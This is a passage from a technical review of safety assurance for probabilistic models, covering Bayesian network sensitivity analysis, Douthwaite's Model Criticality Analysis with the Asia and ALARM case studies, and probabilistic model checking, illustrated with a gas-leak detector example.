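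The frequency of steam is also poorly known, and it matters once an alarm has sounded. But if the designers add a sensor so the computer can read directly whether steam is escaping, that observation blocks the path from the imaginary parent, and the safety argument no longer depends on the frequency. The designers still need to know how often steam sets off the detectors.

Each proof holds only for a given set of observations. If someone later enters production losses as evidence of a leak, the cost table starts to affect the result. The proofs also depend on the arrows. An analyst using the network without steam would wrongly prove that the two detectors' false alarms are independent when there is no leak. Plant records can refute this if they show both detectors giving false alarms together far more often than independence would predict.

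### Unused variables and monotonic behaviour

A variable can also have no effect because the table it feeds has identical rows for all the variable's values. Suppose the developers add a variable for whether a detector is switched off for repair, draw an arrow from it to the alarm, and copy the same probabilities into the rows for "on" and "off". The graph will look right in a walkthrough, but the model will count the lack of an alarm as evidence that there is no leak even when the detector is off. A short program can find every such arrow by comparing rows. Some unused variables are harmless, like the cost of lost production, so someone still has to decide which ones should have an effect.

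A monotonicity check tests whether each reading changes a probability in the expected direction. An extra alarm, for example, should never lower the probability of a leak. With one detector, this requires only that the alarm be more likely with a leak than without one. With several detectors, the analyst compares every two sets of readings that differ in only one reading. Ten yes-or-no readings give 5,120 comparisons, which is easy, but 25 give about 420 million. Violations are most likely in probability tables learned from a few cases, where one odd record can reverse the order of two probabilities. Experts must supply the expected direction for each reading because some readings should lower the probability of a leak, as a steam reading should after an alarm.

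### How far a parameter can move before the decision changes

A one-way sensitivity analysis varies one parameter and holds the others fixed. The analyst could simply recompute the answer thousands of times, but the relationship has a form that makes this unnecessary. The answer is P(*a* given *e*) = P(*a* and *e*) / P(*e*), where *e* is the set of observations. Each of the two probabilities on the right is a sum of products of table entries. No product contains more than one entry from the same row of a table, so a parameter *x* never multiplies itself, and both sums are linear in *x*:

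$$P(a\mid e)=\frac{\alpha x+\beta}{\gamma x+\delta}$$

This is the sensitivity function. When one entry changes in a row of more than two, analysts usually scale the others in proportion so that the row still sums to 1. Earlier methods needed three full evaluations of the network for each parameter. Kjærulff and van der Gaag obtain the functions for every parameter at once, with one pass inwards and two outwards through a junction tree, a rearrangement of the network into clusters of variables.

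For the gas-leak network, let *x* be the false-alarm rate. The chance of a leak with an alarm is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, which does not involve *x*, and the chance of an alarm without a leak is 0.99*x*. So

$$P(\text{leak}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.0095}{0.0095+0.99x}$$

At *x* = 0.020 the function equals 0.32. It falls to the shutdown threshold of 0.30 at *x* = 0.0224, and at higher values of *x* the plant keeps running after an alarm. The other two parameters have their own functions and limits.

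| Parameter | Value in the model | Slope of the answer at that value | Value at which the decision reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a leak | 0.010 | 22 | 0.0089 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.020 | −11 | 0.0224 |
| Detection rate | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.85 |

These limits show how much evidence each parameter needs. To estimate a rate of about 0.02 to within 0.0024 at 95% confidence, the plant needs roughly

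$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times0.02\times0.98}{0.0024^2}\approx13{,}000$$

leak-free observations. At one check an hour, that takes about 18 months, and longer if false alarms come in clusters. The detection rate has much more room, and about 50 trials with test gas would do. An engineer who spent the whole budget on the detection rate, perhaps because missed leaks sound more alarming, would leave the shutdown decision almost as uncertain as before.

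The slope alone can mislead, because a sensitivity function is usually a curve. Suppose the developers had entered a false-alarm rate of 0.10. The answer would be 0.088 and the slope only −0.8. If the true rate were 0.02, extrapolating from that slope would give an answer of about 0.15, but the correct answer would be 0.32. *Exploiting Evidence-dependent Sensitivity Bounds* (Renooij and van der Gaag, 2012) shows how to identify parameters that have a small slope at their current value but lie close to the bend in the curve, where a modest shift can have a large effect.

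Some decisions have more than one threshold. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (Charitos and van der Gaag, 2012) analyses a network that tracks pneumonia in ventilated intensive-care patients. In its example, the doctor withholds treatment if the probability of pneumonia is below 0.12, treats at once if it is above 0.64, and orders more tests if it is in between. One patient has a probability of 0.134 on the fourth day, so the doctor orders tests. The network assumes that 70% of patients with pneumonia have a raised white-cell count. If the true figure were below 67.6%, the doctor would withhold treatment instead.

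That network is dynamic, meaning that it repeats the same tables for every day. A parameter then occurs several times in the calculation, and the answer becomes a quotient of polynomials whose order grows with the number of days. When a parameter occurs only once, the answer can only rise or only fall as the parameter increases, so it crosses each threshold at most once. In a dynamic network, the answer can cross a threshold and then cross back. An analyst who tests only the two ends of a parameter's range could therefore miss values in between that lead to a different decision.

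### A bound on how far an answer can move

Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, prove a limit that holds for any Bayesian network. It uses odds, where a probability *p* has odds of *p* / (1 − *p*). If *x* is a parameter of a two-state variable and *p* is the answer, then the slope of the answer is never steeper than *p*(1 − *p*) / (*x*(1 − *x*)). Integrating this over a change from *x* to *x′*, which moves the answer from *p* to *p′*, gives

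$$\left|\ln\frac{p'/(1-p')}{p/(1-p)}\right|\le\left|\ln\frac{x'/(1-x')}{x/(1-x)}\right|$$

The odds of the answer cannot change by a larger factor than the odds of the parameter. When the false-alarm rate rises from 0.020 to 0.0224, its odds grow by a factor of 1.123. The odds of a leak fall by a factor of 1.120, just inside the limit. An analyst who knew only the original answer of 0.32 and the change in the parameter could calculate that the new answer lies between 0.299 and 0.350, and conclude that the shutdown decision is in doubt.

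Under this bound, an answer of 0.9 is certain to stay within 0.05 of its original value if the parameter's odds change by less than 59%. For an answer of 0.6, the limit is 23%. Near-certain answers are therefore robust, and small errors matter most when the answer is middling and the parameter is close to 0 or 1. Chan and Darwiche measure robustness by the absolute change in the answer, which is a poor measure for rare accidents. A risk that rises from one in a million to one in 100,000 barely changes in absolute terms, but it is ten times greater.

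The fragile combination occurs in a small, realistic network about a fire alarm. When there is a report of people leaving a building but no smoke, the network gives a 50% chance that someone has tampered with the alarm. Raising the prior chance of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 increases this probability to 65%, as does lowering the chance of a false report from 0.01 to 0.0047. A constructed example is more extreme. One signal is almost never on, another is almost never off, the chances of an exception are equally small, and a device reports that the two signals agree. Given that report, they are equally likely to be both on or both off. If the tiny chance that the first signal is on becomes exactly zero, the probability that both are on drops from 0.5 to 0. The bound still holds because the odds of the parameter have changed by an infinite factor.

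Sensitivities also depend on the observations, and a network with 25 sensors that each have three possible readings has about 850 billion combinations of readings. The bound avoids most of the work of checking them because it depends only on the values of the parameter and the answer. *Evidence-invariant Sensitivity Bounds* (Renooij and van der Gaag, 2012) uses the bound in this way and shows that it also holds for variables with more than two states. Whatever the observations, a parameter of 0.5 cannot have a slope above 1, while a parameter of 0.02 can have a slope of nearly 13. Analysts can therefore concentrate on parameters near 0 or 1, although these may be most of the parameters in a safety model, since such models contain many small failure rates. Douthwaite lists an analysis of parameter bounds, based on Chan's work, as one way to judge whether the evidence for a network is sufficient.

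### Experiments with imprecise numbers

The best-known experiments on imprecise probabilities in belief networks seem to show that precision hardly matters. *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 2013) summarises work that the team first published in 1996. They took three networks for liver and bile diseases, with 42, 146 and 245 variables, and added random errors to the probabilities. Even at the lowest of three error levels, an error of one standard deviation multiplied or divided the odds by ten, which turns a probability of 0.8 into 0.98 or 0.29. They tested 270 distorted networks and the three originals on simulated patients, and measured the average probability that each network gave to the correct diagnosis.

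The average fell only modestly, except at the highest noise level, where some kinds of error caused a sharp decline. Errors in the probability that a disease causes a symptom did the most harm. Henrion and colleagues conclude that identifying the right diseases, findings and relationships is much more important than quantifying them precisely. Chan and Darwiche's bound explains part of the result, because many of the answers were close to certain.

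However, an average can hide serious errors, as an example from the same paper shows. Suppose 70% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease. System A always gives a probability of 0.7. System B gives 1 half the time and 0.4 the other half, at random. Both have an average score of 0.58 (the paper gives 0.56, an arithmetic error). But a doctor who treats patients when the probability of disease is above 0.5 would treat all of them under System A and only half under System B. Kjærulff and van der Gaag object to the experiments because errors in the parameters show up in how much the probabilities vary, and averaging removes that variation. They also cite a study by Coupé and colleagues that found high sensitivities with real patient data.

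Henrion and colleagues expect decisions to be at least as robust as diagnoses, and there is a reasonable argument for this. If the detector's true false-alarm rate is 0.0224, the probability of a leak is almost exactly 0.30, the threshold at which shutting down and continuing to run have the same expected loss. The wrong choice therefore adds almost nothing to the expected loss. The argument fails if the error puts the true probability far past the threshold, or if the threshold was set using too low a loss for a missed leak.

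The team simulated the patients from the full medical network, so its structure was guaranteed to be correct and the experiments could not test it. They also warn that networks used for prediction may be more sensitive than those used for diagnosis, and that systematic bias may have different effects from random noise. The gas plant example supports their emphasis on structure. In the two-detector network without steam, the false-alarm rate would have to rise from 0.020 to 0.032 before two alarms no longer triggered an evacuation at the 0.90 threshold. A sensitivity analysis would therefore indicate that the decision is robust, but adding steam to the network reverses it.

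### Changing several parameters together

Limits set separately for each parameter are too wide when several parameters are wrong at once. In the single-detector network, a 10% error in any one of the three parameters does not change the shutdown decision, but errors of about 4% in all three can. With a prior leak probability of 0.0096, a detection rate of 0.915 and a false-alarm rate of 0.0208, the probability of a leak given an alarm falls just below the shutdown threshold of 0.30.

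A one-way analysis can also wrongly suggest that a table is irrelevant. In *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (2012), Chan and Darwiche use the fire alarm example again, this time with smoke and people leaving, where the chance of tampering is 2.87%. They look for changes that would reduce it to 1%. No change to a single number in the alarm's table is enough, but changing several of its numbers together is.

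Joint changes can also be easier to achieve in practice. In another of their examples, a blood test and a urine test disagree and the probability of pregnancy is 90%. To raise it to 95% by changing one number, the designer could cut the blood test's false-positive rate from 10% to 5%. Cutting that rate to 5.8% would also be enough if the test's false-negative rate fell from 30% to 19.1%. Finding such changes within one table takes about as much computing as a one-way analysis, but changes that span several tables take more. In general, the numerator and denominator of the sensitivity function can each have a term for every combination of parameters, which means up to 1,024 terms each for ten parameters.

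### Interval parameters

Sometimes the evidence supports only a range for a parameter. A Bayesian network with ranges instead of single numbers is one kind of credal network, and its answer is also a range. Suppose the chance of a leak is between 0.005 and 0.02 and the false-alarm rate is between 0.01 and 0.03, with the detection rate still at 0.95. The lowest answer combines the rarest leaks with the most false alarms, and the highest combines the opposite ends:

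$$\frac{0.95\times0.005}{0.95\times0.005+0.03\times0.995}\approx0.14\qquad\frac{0.95\times0.02}{0.95\times0.02+0.01\times0.98}\approx0.66$$

The range includes 0.30, so the evidence is not enough to decide whether the plant should shut down after one alarm. Every value in the range is below 0.90, so one alarm should not trigger an evacuation. If the structure and the parameter ranges are right, this second conclusion is proven and needs no more data on these two parameters.

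When the parameters can vary independently and each occurs only once, the answer can only rise or only fall as one parameter increases, so its highest and lowest values lie at the ends of the parameters' ranges. The analyst then has to check every combination of ends, which is 4 for two parameters but more than a million for 20. Wide ranges on many parameters also tend to give a range of answers too wide to be useful. Interval Markov models apply the same idea to the probabilities of moving between states.

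### What varying one input at a time misses

A global sensitivity analysis treats all the uncertain parameters as random at the same time and asks how much of the variation in the answer comes from each. The usual measures are Sobol indices. If *f* is the answer and θ*ᵢ* is a parameter, the first index is

$$S_i=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(E[f\mid\theta_i]\right)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

which is the share of the variance that θ*ᵢ* explains by itself. A second index, the total index, adds the variance that arises only when θ*ᵢ* and other parameters vary together.

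Suppose the chance of a leak and the false-alarm rate are each equally likely to be at either end of the ranges above. The four possible answers are then 0.14, 0.32, 0.39 and 0.66. The chance of a leak explains 62% of the variance and the false-alarm rate 36%. Their interaction explains only about 1%, so a one-way analysis would miss little here.

Other networks have stronger interactions. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2024) gives a small example with two medical tests and a disease. The slopes for the two tests' chances of being positive are only 0.015 and 0.060, so neither seems important, but the probability of disease rises steeply when both chances increase together. The paper's method adds each uncertain parameter to the network as an extra parent, much like the imaginary parent in the d-separation test, and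 then compresses the enlarged tables to keep the calculation feasible.

They tested it on eight networks, including ALARM. Interactions accounted for up to about 15% of the variance for a single parameter, in a network for liver disease, and about 2% in ALARM. In a network they built from a European survey on the COVID-19 pandemic, the correlation between ranking the parameters by slope and by Sobol index was only about 0.5. One parameter had a slope of 0.161 but explained less than 0.2% of the variance. The calculations took an average of about 13 seconds for the slowest network and less than a second for half of the networks.

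These results depend on how uncertain the analyst assumes each parameter to be. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli gave every parameter a variance of 0.02, which is a standard deviation of about 0.14. That is moderate for a probability near 0.5 but very large for a small one. The gas detector's false-alarm rate cannot have this variance, because a quantity between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.02 has a variance of at most 0.0196. In a safety analysis, the spread for each parameter has to be based on the evidence for that parameter, such as the number of leak-free checks. The method also assumes that the parameters are independent, and it cannot vary two probabilities in the same row of a table separately.

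Software is available for the simpler analyses. SamIam, from Darwiche's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, finds the parameter changes that would give an answer the required value. The bnmonitor package for the R language draws sensitivity functions, and the YODO algorithm computes their exact slopes.

### Sensitivity to observations

The analyst can also hold the parameters fixed and vary the observations. In the single-detector network, a silent detector lowers the probability of a leak from 1% to 0.05%. In the network with two detectors and steam, the probability is 48% if both detectors sound but less than 5% if only one does. A detector that has failed silently can therefore prevent a shutdown during a leak, even while the other detector is sounding. The analyst can find such faults by changing one reading at a time, for every combination of readings that matters, and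 noting where the decision reverses.

Sobol indices can also rank the observations when there are too many combinations. *Global Sensitivity Analysis in Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2021) computes them for networks in project risk management and reliability engineering, where random simulation would need millions of computationally demanding samples. The method allows for correlated inputs, which matters for sensors because readings with a common cause, such as a leak or steam, tend to change together. But an index averages over all the readings possible in the network, so a sensor that is decisive only in a rare emergency can have a very low index.

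## Ranking the parts of a model by their effect on safety

Douthwaite's Model Criticality Analysis considers both the influence of each part and the harm that a wrong answer could do. An ordinary sensitivity analysis measures only influence. The method gives every model in a system, and every variable in a Bayesian network, an index from 0 (most critical) to 4 (least critical). Developers can then put most of their effort into the parts where an error could do the most harm.

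### Ranking whole models

The analysts start with a diagram that links each function of the system to the models behind it. They then do a failure modes and effects analysis, a standard technique for listing the ways each function can fail and the consequences. Douthwaite grades the consequences on the five-point scale in DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance on software: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no effect. Each model is given the grade of the worst failure that an error in it could cause.

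A model's authority category describes how far a safety function depends on it. A network that shuts down the gas plant by itself has full authority, unless something outside it, such as a fixed pressure limit, can check its output. A network that only advises an operator has much less authority. Analysts look up the authority and the severity in a matrix to get the index. Douthwaite uses the same scheme for the variables inside a network, where each variable's authority depends on a score between 0 and 1.

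| Authority | Model | Variable's score | Catastrophic | Hazardous | Major | Minor | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts with no outside check | Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | Acts alone, with an outside check | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | Acts as one of a group, with an outside check | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | Only advises | 0.2 to 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
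| 4 | Has no part in any safety function | Below 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the thesis, the matrix for variables has a 2 in the bottom row under "minor". This is almost certainly a misprint, because it would make a negligible influence on a minor harm more critical than a negligible influence on a catastrophe. It would also mean that no variable could get an index of 4 in a network that has an output of minor severity, yet Douthwaite's results for such a network include a variable with that index.

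### Scoring a variable's influence

The score uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain a variable is:

$$H(X)=-\sum_i P(x_i)\log P(x_i)$$

If H(*X* | *Y*) is the average entropy of *X* that remains once *Y* is known, then

$$U(X\mid Y)=\frac{H(X)-H(X\mid Y)}{H(X)},\qquad \text{score}=\max U(X\mid Y)$$

*U* is the share of the uncertainty about *X* that learning *Y* removes. The numerator, mutual information, is a common measure in sensitivity analysis. Douthwaite divides it by H(*X*) so that every score falls between 0 and 1 and fits a fixed set of categories.

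In the single-detector network, the entropy of the leak is 0.081 bits before a reading and 0.033 bits on average afterwards. A reading therefore removes 59% of the uncertainty about the leak, which gives the detector an influence score of 0.59. Knowing whether there is a leak removes only 25% of the uncertainty about the detector. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it would not show this difference. A score of 0.59 puts the detector in authority category 2, and if the plant grades a missed leak as catastrophic, the detector's index is 1.

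The second modification replaces the usual average of a variable's influence over its states with a maximum. Douthwaite sets the variable to each state in turn and keeps the highest score, because safety engineers care about the strongest effect it can have. However, *U* is already an average over the states of *Y*, and the chapter that sets out the method gives no formula for a single state.

The obvious ways to calculate the score give different results. If the score is the share of uncertainty removed, a silent detector scores 0.92 and an alarm scores about −10, because the alarm replaces near-certainty that there is no leak with a 32% chance of one. If the score is instead how far the probabilities shift (the Kullback–Leibler divergence divided by the same entropy), silence scores 0.14 and an alarm scores about 16. Neither version stays between 0 and 1, so another team could not be sure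 of reproducing Douthwaite's scores from that description alone.

### The Asia network

If a safety function uses a variable in a network directly, that variable gets the severity of the worst failure that an error in it could cause. All other variables start with "no effect". For every pair of variables, the analysts then look up an index in the matrix, using the first variable's influence on the second and the second variable's severity. A variable's final index is the most critical one it receives from any pair.

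Douthwaite demonstrates this on the eight-variable chest-disease network, which is known as Asia because one of its variables is a recent visit there.

| Variable | Severity | Index before counting influence | Final index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to Asia | No effect | 4 | 3 |
| Smoking | No effect | 4 | 2 |
| Tuberculosis | Major | 2 | 2 |
| Lung cancer | Hazardous | 0 | 0 |
| Bronchitis | Major | 2 | 2 |
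| Tuberculosis or lung cancer | No effect | 4 | 2 |
| Breathlessness | Minor | 4 | 4 |
| X-ray result | No effect | 4 | 0 |

The X-ray result moves from the least critical index to the most critical because the lung-cancer diagnosis depends heavily on it, even though no safety function uses it directly. A review of only the diagnoses would have missed it.

Some of the other figures do not follow from the method. The matrix gives starting values of 1 for tuberculosis and bronchitis, rather than the published 2, and 2 for breathlessness, rather than the published 4. The published figures would fit if Douthwaite had graded all three one step less severe than he states.

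The index for "tuberculosis or lung cancer" is a more serious problem. The X-ray is connected to lung cancer only through this variable, so the X-ray cannot carry more information about lung cancer than the variable does. With the probabilities normally used for Asia, knowing the X-ray result removes 60% of the uncertainty about lung cancer on average, and knowing "tuberculosis or lung cancer" removes 87%. A score of 0.87 for influence on a hazardous output gives an index of 0. The thesis lists an index of 2, which would give the variable about half as many checks as the X-ray.

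### The ALARM case study

For a larger test, Douthwaite invented a hospital system that treats intensive-care patients without a doctor's oversight. It can give morphine for pain and epinephrine for anaphylactic shock, a severe allergic reaction. It also calls staff and displays the patient's condition. One of its four networks, ALARM, has 37 variables and makes the diagnoses on which the drug treatment depends.

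The failure analysis graded a missed dose of epinephrine as catastrophic. Because nothing checks ALARM's diagnosis before the system acts on it, the network as a whole got an index of 0. Two networks that jointly decide when to call staff got 1, and one that only prepares information for display got 4.

The index of 1 for the pair of networks is questionable. Douthwaite put them in authority category 2 because each backs up the other, but his definitions also require an outside check for that category, and he describes none. Without that check, they belong in category 0 and their index is 0. Two networks also give weak protection if they share a fault, and Douthwaite's diagram shows three of the system's four networks depending on a single data-gathering activity.

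Within ALARM, the anaphylaxis variable was among those ranked highest. Other variables rose because of their influence.

| Variable | Index before counting influence | Final index |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis | 0 | 0 |
| Pulmonary capillary wedge pressure | 4 | 0 |
| Patient history | 4 | 2 |
| Lung ventilation | 4 | 3 |
| Disconnected device | 4 | 4 |

Wedge pressure, measured with a catheter, helps doctors judge how well the left side of the heart is working. Its role resembles that of the X-ray in the Asia network. Patient history has a low influence on the diagnosis of left ventricular failure, but an error in that diagnosis could be catastrophic, so history gets an index of 2.

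A mistake in the severity grades would carry over into the ranking, and the case study seems to contain one. The failure analysis lists an unneeded dose of morphine as hazardous, because an overdose can kill, and traces it to an error in the "insufficient anaesthesia" variable. Yet the severity table lists that variable as minor, which is the grade for failing to give morphine when the patient needs it. Since a variable takes the grade of its worst failure, this one should be hazardous, and its index before counting influence should be 0 rather than 2.

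### More work for higher ranks

Engineers already put more effort into ordinary software when it is more critical. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical software that still affects safety. According to slides from the NDIA, a defence-industry association, the US military's scheme requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code of the most critical software, plus in-depth safety testing. One level down, the scheme does not require code analysis.

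Douthwaite suggests two ways to do the same for a probabilistic model. The first varies the number of objectives, which are claims that developers must establish and justify, such as the accuracy of a variable's parameters. Each model or variable has 17 objectives in four groups: structure, parameters, definition and overall behaviour. As the index gets less critical, developers drop the most detailed objectives in each group.

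The second way keeps every objective and varies the strength of the evidence. For parameters learned from data, Douthwaite links the index to a confidence level. The last column below shows this for a parameter of the patient-history variable, assuming it was estimated at 66% from 50 records.

| Index | Objectives (first way) | Confidence level (second way) | Interval for the 66% estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
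| 0 | 17 | 99.9% | 42.9% to 83.3% |
| 1 | 13 | 99% | 47.8% to 80.4% |
| 2 | 9 | 95% | 52.1% to 77.7% |
| 3 | 5 | 90% | 54.4% to 75.9% |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 57.9% to 73.2% |

The developers compare the interval with the range in which the parameter can vary without changing the output unacceptably. In the example this range is 50% to 81%. Patient history has an index of 2, so its 95% interval has to fit, and it does. At an index of 1, the 99.9% interval would have to fit. It does not, so the developers would need about 106 records with the same proportion, roughly double the original number. Douthwaite took the 50% and 81% from a different network for convenience, so the example illustrates the procedure but is not evidence about ALARM's accuracy.

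Douthwaite prefers the second way, which gives every objective at least some attention. If a change to the network makes a variable more critical, the developers can strengthen the evidence they have instead of starting on objectives they skipped. The drawback is the amount of work. The case study produced more than 200 objectives, and he estimates that MUNIN, a published network with over 1,000 variables, could produce more than ten thousand.

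### Variables that matter only in combination

The scores come from changing one variable at a time, with no others observed. Douthwaite calls the result a first-order approximation because it misses influences that appear only when another variable is also observed.

The steam in the two-detector network is one of these. Suppose steam escapes during 1% of checks and always sets off both detectors. Before anyone reads the detectors, steam and leaks are independent, so steam scores 0 for its influence on the leak. Its index is 4, and under the first scheme it would get one objective out of 17. But once both detectors have sounded, the probability of a leak is 48%. Learning that steam is escaping lowers it to about 1%, and learning that it is not raises it to about 99%. If the analysts enter the two alarms and repeat the analysis, steam scores about 0.9, and with the leak graded catastrophic,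 its index becomes 0.

Analysts can therefore correct much of this weakness by repeating the analysis for the combinations of readings that precede a dangerous decision. They have to choose those combinations themselves, since a large network has too many to test. Douthwaite also allows other sensitivity measures, provided that they score every pair of variables, can score the two directions differently and fit the same categories.

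The score also measures how much a variable's value reveals, not how much harm an error in its table would do. The detector's table contains both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate, and a single score for the whole detector cannot show that the false-alarm rate needs far more evidence. The ranking is better for choosing which variables to analyze parameter by parameter than for replacing that analysis.

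### The matrix as a rule of thumb

Douthwaite modelled his matrices on one in *MIL-STD-882E*, a US Department of Defense standard for system safety. That matrix combines the severity of a hazard with the degree of control that software has over it. According to a passage quoted by LDRA, a seller of software-testing tools, the standard uses control instead of the probability of failure because engineers cannot estimate software's reliability as they do hardware's. Douthwaite's method likewise leaves out how likely a variable is to be wrong, so a table based on a million records gets the same index as one based on a guess if their influence and severity match.

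Douthwaite changed the meaning of the bottom row when he borrowed the military matrix. In the military version, which NDIA slides reproduce, that row is for software with no safety impact, and every entry in it is 5, the lowest index. In Douthwaite's matrix for variables, the row covers any score below 0.2, so a variable that removes 19% of the uncertainty about a catastrophic condition gets the same index as one with no connection to that condition.

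Categories also create sharp steps. Douthwaite points out that scores of 0.61 and 0.79 share a category while 0.81 falls in the next. These steps can reverse the ranking that follows from Douthwaite's definition of criticality as the product of contribution and severity. A variable that scores 0.81 for influence on a hazardous output gets an index of 0 and ranks above one that scores 0.59 for influence on a catastrophic output, which gets 1. If the catastrophic failure is ten times as bad, the second variable's product is about seven times larger. A variable that affects ten dangerous outputs also ranks no higher than one that affects a single output equally strongly, because only the most critical pair counts.

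Douthwaite defends the categories as a practical compromise, because a continuous scale would be hard to turn into a list of tasks. He advises developers to treat the matrices as heuristics until someone has tested them in a real project. There appears to be no published account of anyone else using the method since. Given these problems, using the ranking to add checks to a variable is safer than using it to remove checks.

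*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) instead proposes estimating the risk from a whole model numerically, for complex models in safety-critical work, including Bayesian models and deep neural networks. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", a British legal test under which a risk is tolerable only if reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. The assessment weighs a proposed model's benefits against its risks, so it can show that a team should not use the model at all, whereas Douthwaite's ranking only helps to divide the work of checking it. But the assessment needs estimates of how often the model will cause harm, and such estimates differed widely between teams in the European benchmark exercises.

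## Formal verification of probabilistic models

Formal verification means proving that a model has a stated property in every case the property covers. One kind, probabilistic model checking, computes a probability over all the behaviours of a Markov model. It answers the many safety questions that are about a sequence of events, such as whether a detector fails before anyone repairs it.

### Building and checking a Markov model

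*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the model checker Storm, describes the method in three steps. The analyst builds the model, the program solves equations to find the probability that the property holds, and it can then produce diagnostic information, such as the choices that lead to the result.

Suppose one of the gas plant's detectors has degraded. Each day technicians repair it with probability 0.90, it fails completely with probability 0.02, and otherwise it stays degraded. The states of the Markov model are degraded, repaired and failed. The analyst treats repaired and failed as final because the question is only which comes first.

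The analyst then states the property in temporal logic, a notation for claims about what happens over time. Given the query P=? [F failed], the program computes the probability that the model ever reaches the failed state. If the analyst writes P≤0.03 [F failed] instead, the program reports only whether that probability is at most 0.03.

Let *p* be the probability of failure before repair. The detector either fails today or stays degraded and faces the same probability tomorrow, so

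$$p = 0.02 + 0.08p,\qquad p=\frac{0.02}{0.92}\approx 0.022$$

A larger model has an equation like this for every state, and the program solves them together. A simulation would need about 17,000 runs to estimate the same figure to within a tenth of its value, and nearly 400 million runs for a probability of one in a million, so exact calculation is attractive for rare failures. The solution can still contain numerical errors, which software testing has to address.

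The main obstacle to formal verification is the size of the model. Ten detectors with three states each have 59,049 joint states, and 20 have about 3.5 billion. Model checkers can store very regular models in compressed form. *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a survey by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), mentions an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol in which each model had more than 10 billion states.

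Researchers developed the method in the 1980s to check algorithms that make random choices. Safety engineers can use it to compare a design with a safety integrity level, a standard's limit on the probability or rate of dangerous failure. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a study that checked two airbag designs against the relevant standards and traced the causes of the violations. Other researchers have combined pacemaker designs with probabilistic models of the heart, and some have estimated the reliability of satellites.

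A failure model must distinguish failures that depend on time from those that depend on use. *Probabilistic Model-Based Safety Analysis* (Güdemann and Ortmeier, 2010) shows how to include both. For a part that fails at a steady rate, the chance of failure in each step is the rate multiplied by the length of the step. With a rate of 0.01 per hour and steps of one second, the calculated probability of failure after 100 hours differs from the exact value by less than one in a million. For a part that fails on demand, the model must allow failure only when the system uses the part. If a shut-off valve sticks 1% of the times it is used, and the analyst wrongly applies that 1% every hour, the model gives a 63% chance that the valve is stuck after 100 hours without use.

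The example system has two sensors, a main processor, a backup processor and a monitor that switches to the backup. No single failure stops the output, but eight pairs of failures can. Failures of the monitor and the main processor stop the output only if the monitor fails first, because otherwise it has already switched to the backup. A calculation that ignored this order would overstate the risk.

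### From a single figure to a worst case

Some events in a system are choices, and the analyst may have no basis for assigning them probabilities. Suppose the technicians can postpone a repair by a day, during which the detector fails with probability 0.02 and otherwise stays degraded. In a Markov decision process, repairing and postponing are two actions, and the choice between them is called nondeterminism. The model checker computes the lowest and highest probability of failure over all policies, which are the rules the technicians might use to choose.

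The lowest probability is 0.022, when the technicians never postpone a repair. The highest is 1, because a detector that nobody ever repairs will eventually fail. The value of 1 shows that the plant has no rule against postponing repairs indefinitely, but it doesn't predict what the technicians will do. If the plant allows one postponement per fault, the highest probability falls to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0217, or about 0.041.

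The probabilities themselves may also be uncertain. In an interval Markov model, each is a range. If the chance of repair is between 0.85 and 0.95 and the chance of failure between 0.01 and 0.04, then

$$\frac{0.01}{0.95+0.01}\approx0.010\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.04}{0.85+0.04}\approx0.045$$

are the lowest and highest probabilities of failure before repair. A limit of 0.05 holds for every model in the range. With a limit of 0.03, the single figure of 0.022 passes but the worst case does not, so the plant needs better evidence or faster repairs.

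A parametric Markov model keeps unknown numbers as symbols. With *r* for repair and *f* for failure, the answer is *f* / (*r* + *f*), which stays within the limit of 0.03 if *f* is no more than about 3.1% of *r*. Engineers can use this as a design rule before they know either number.

Using symbols for unknown values also shows when the same unknown appears in several places. Suppose the plant has two detectors, one for each half, and leaks are equally likely in both halves. The first detector misses 10% of leaks on humid days and none on dry days, and the second does the opposite. If θ is the share of humid days, the chance of missing a leak is 0.05θ + 0.05(1 − θ), which is 0.05 for any θ. An interval model with θ between 0.3 and 0.6 lets θ take a different value for each detector. Its worst case is 0.065, which combines 60% humid days for the first detector with 70% dry days for the second,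 although both cannot be true.

Real systems have to meet several requirements, and each may fail in a different region of the parameters. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (Chi, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) maps these regions approximately and calculates how many randomly drawn parameter settings a tester needs to discover the violations. If a requirement fails in 1% of settings, 300 independent draws have about a 5% chance of missing the violation. Fewer draws may be enough when the regions overlap, because one setting can then expose several violations. The calculation depends on the assumed distribution of settings, which was uniform in the paper's experiments rather than measured in operation.

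All these models have a finite number of states, but position and temperature vary continuously. One way to prove a bound for a continuous model is a supermartingale certificate, a function whose expected value does not rise from one step to the next. A simple one for the detector assigns 1 to the failed state, 0 to the repaired state and 0.022 to the degraded state. From the degraded state, the expected value after a day is 0.02 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.022 = 0.0218, which is below 0.022. This proves that the probability of failure is at most 0.022, and a reader can check it without solving the equations. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, extend such certificates to continuous models with unknown parameters. Their software finds the certificates automatically when polynomials can describe the model, but so far they have tried it only on random walks,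 in which a single point drifts at random.
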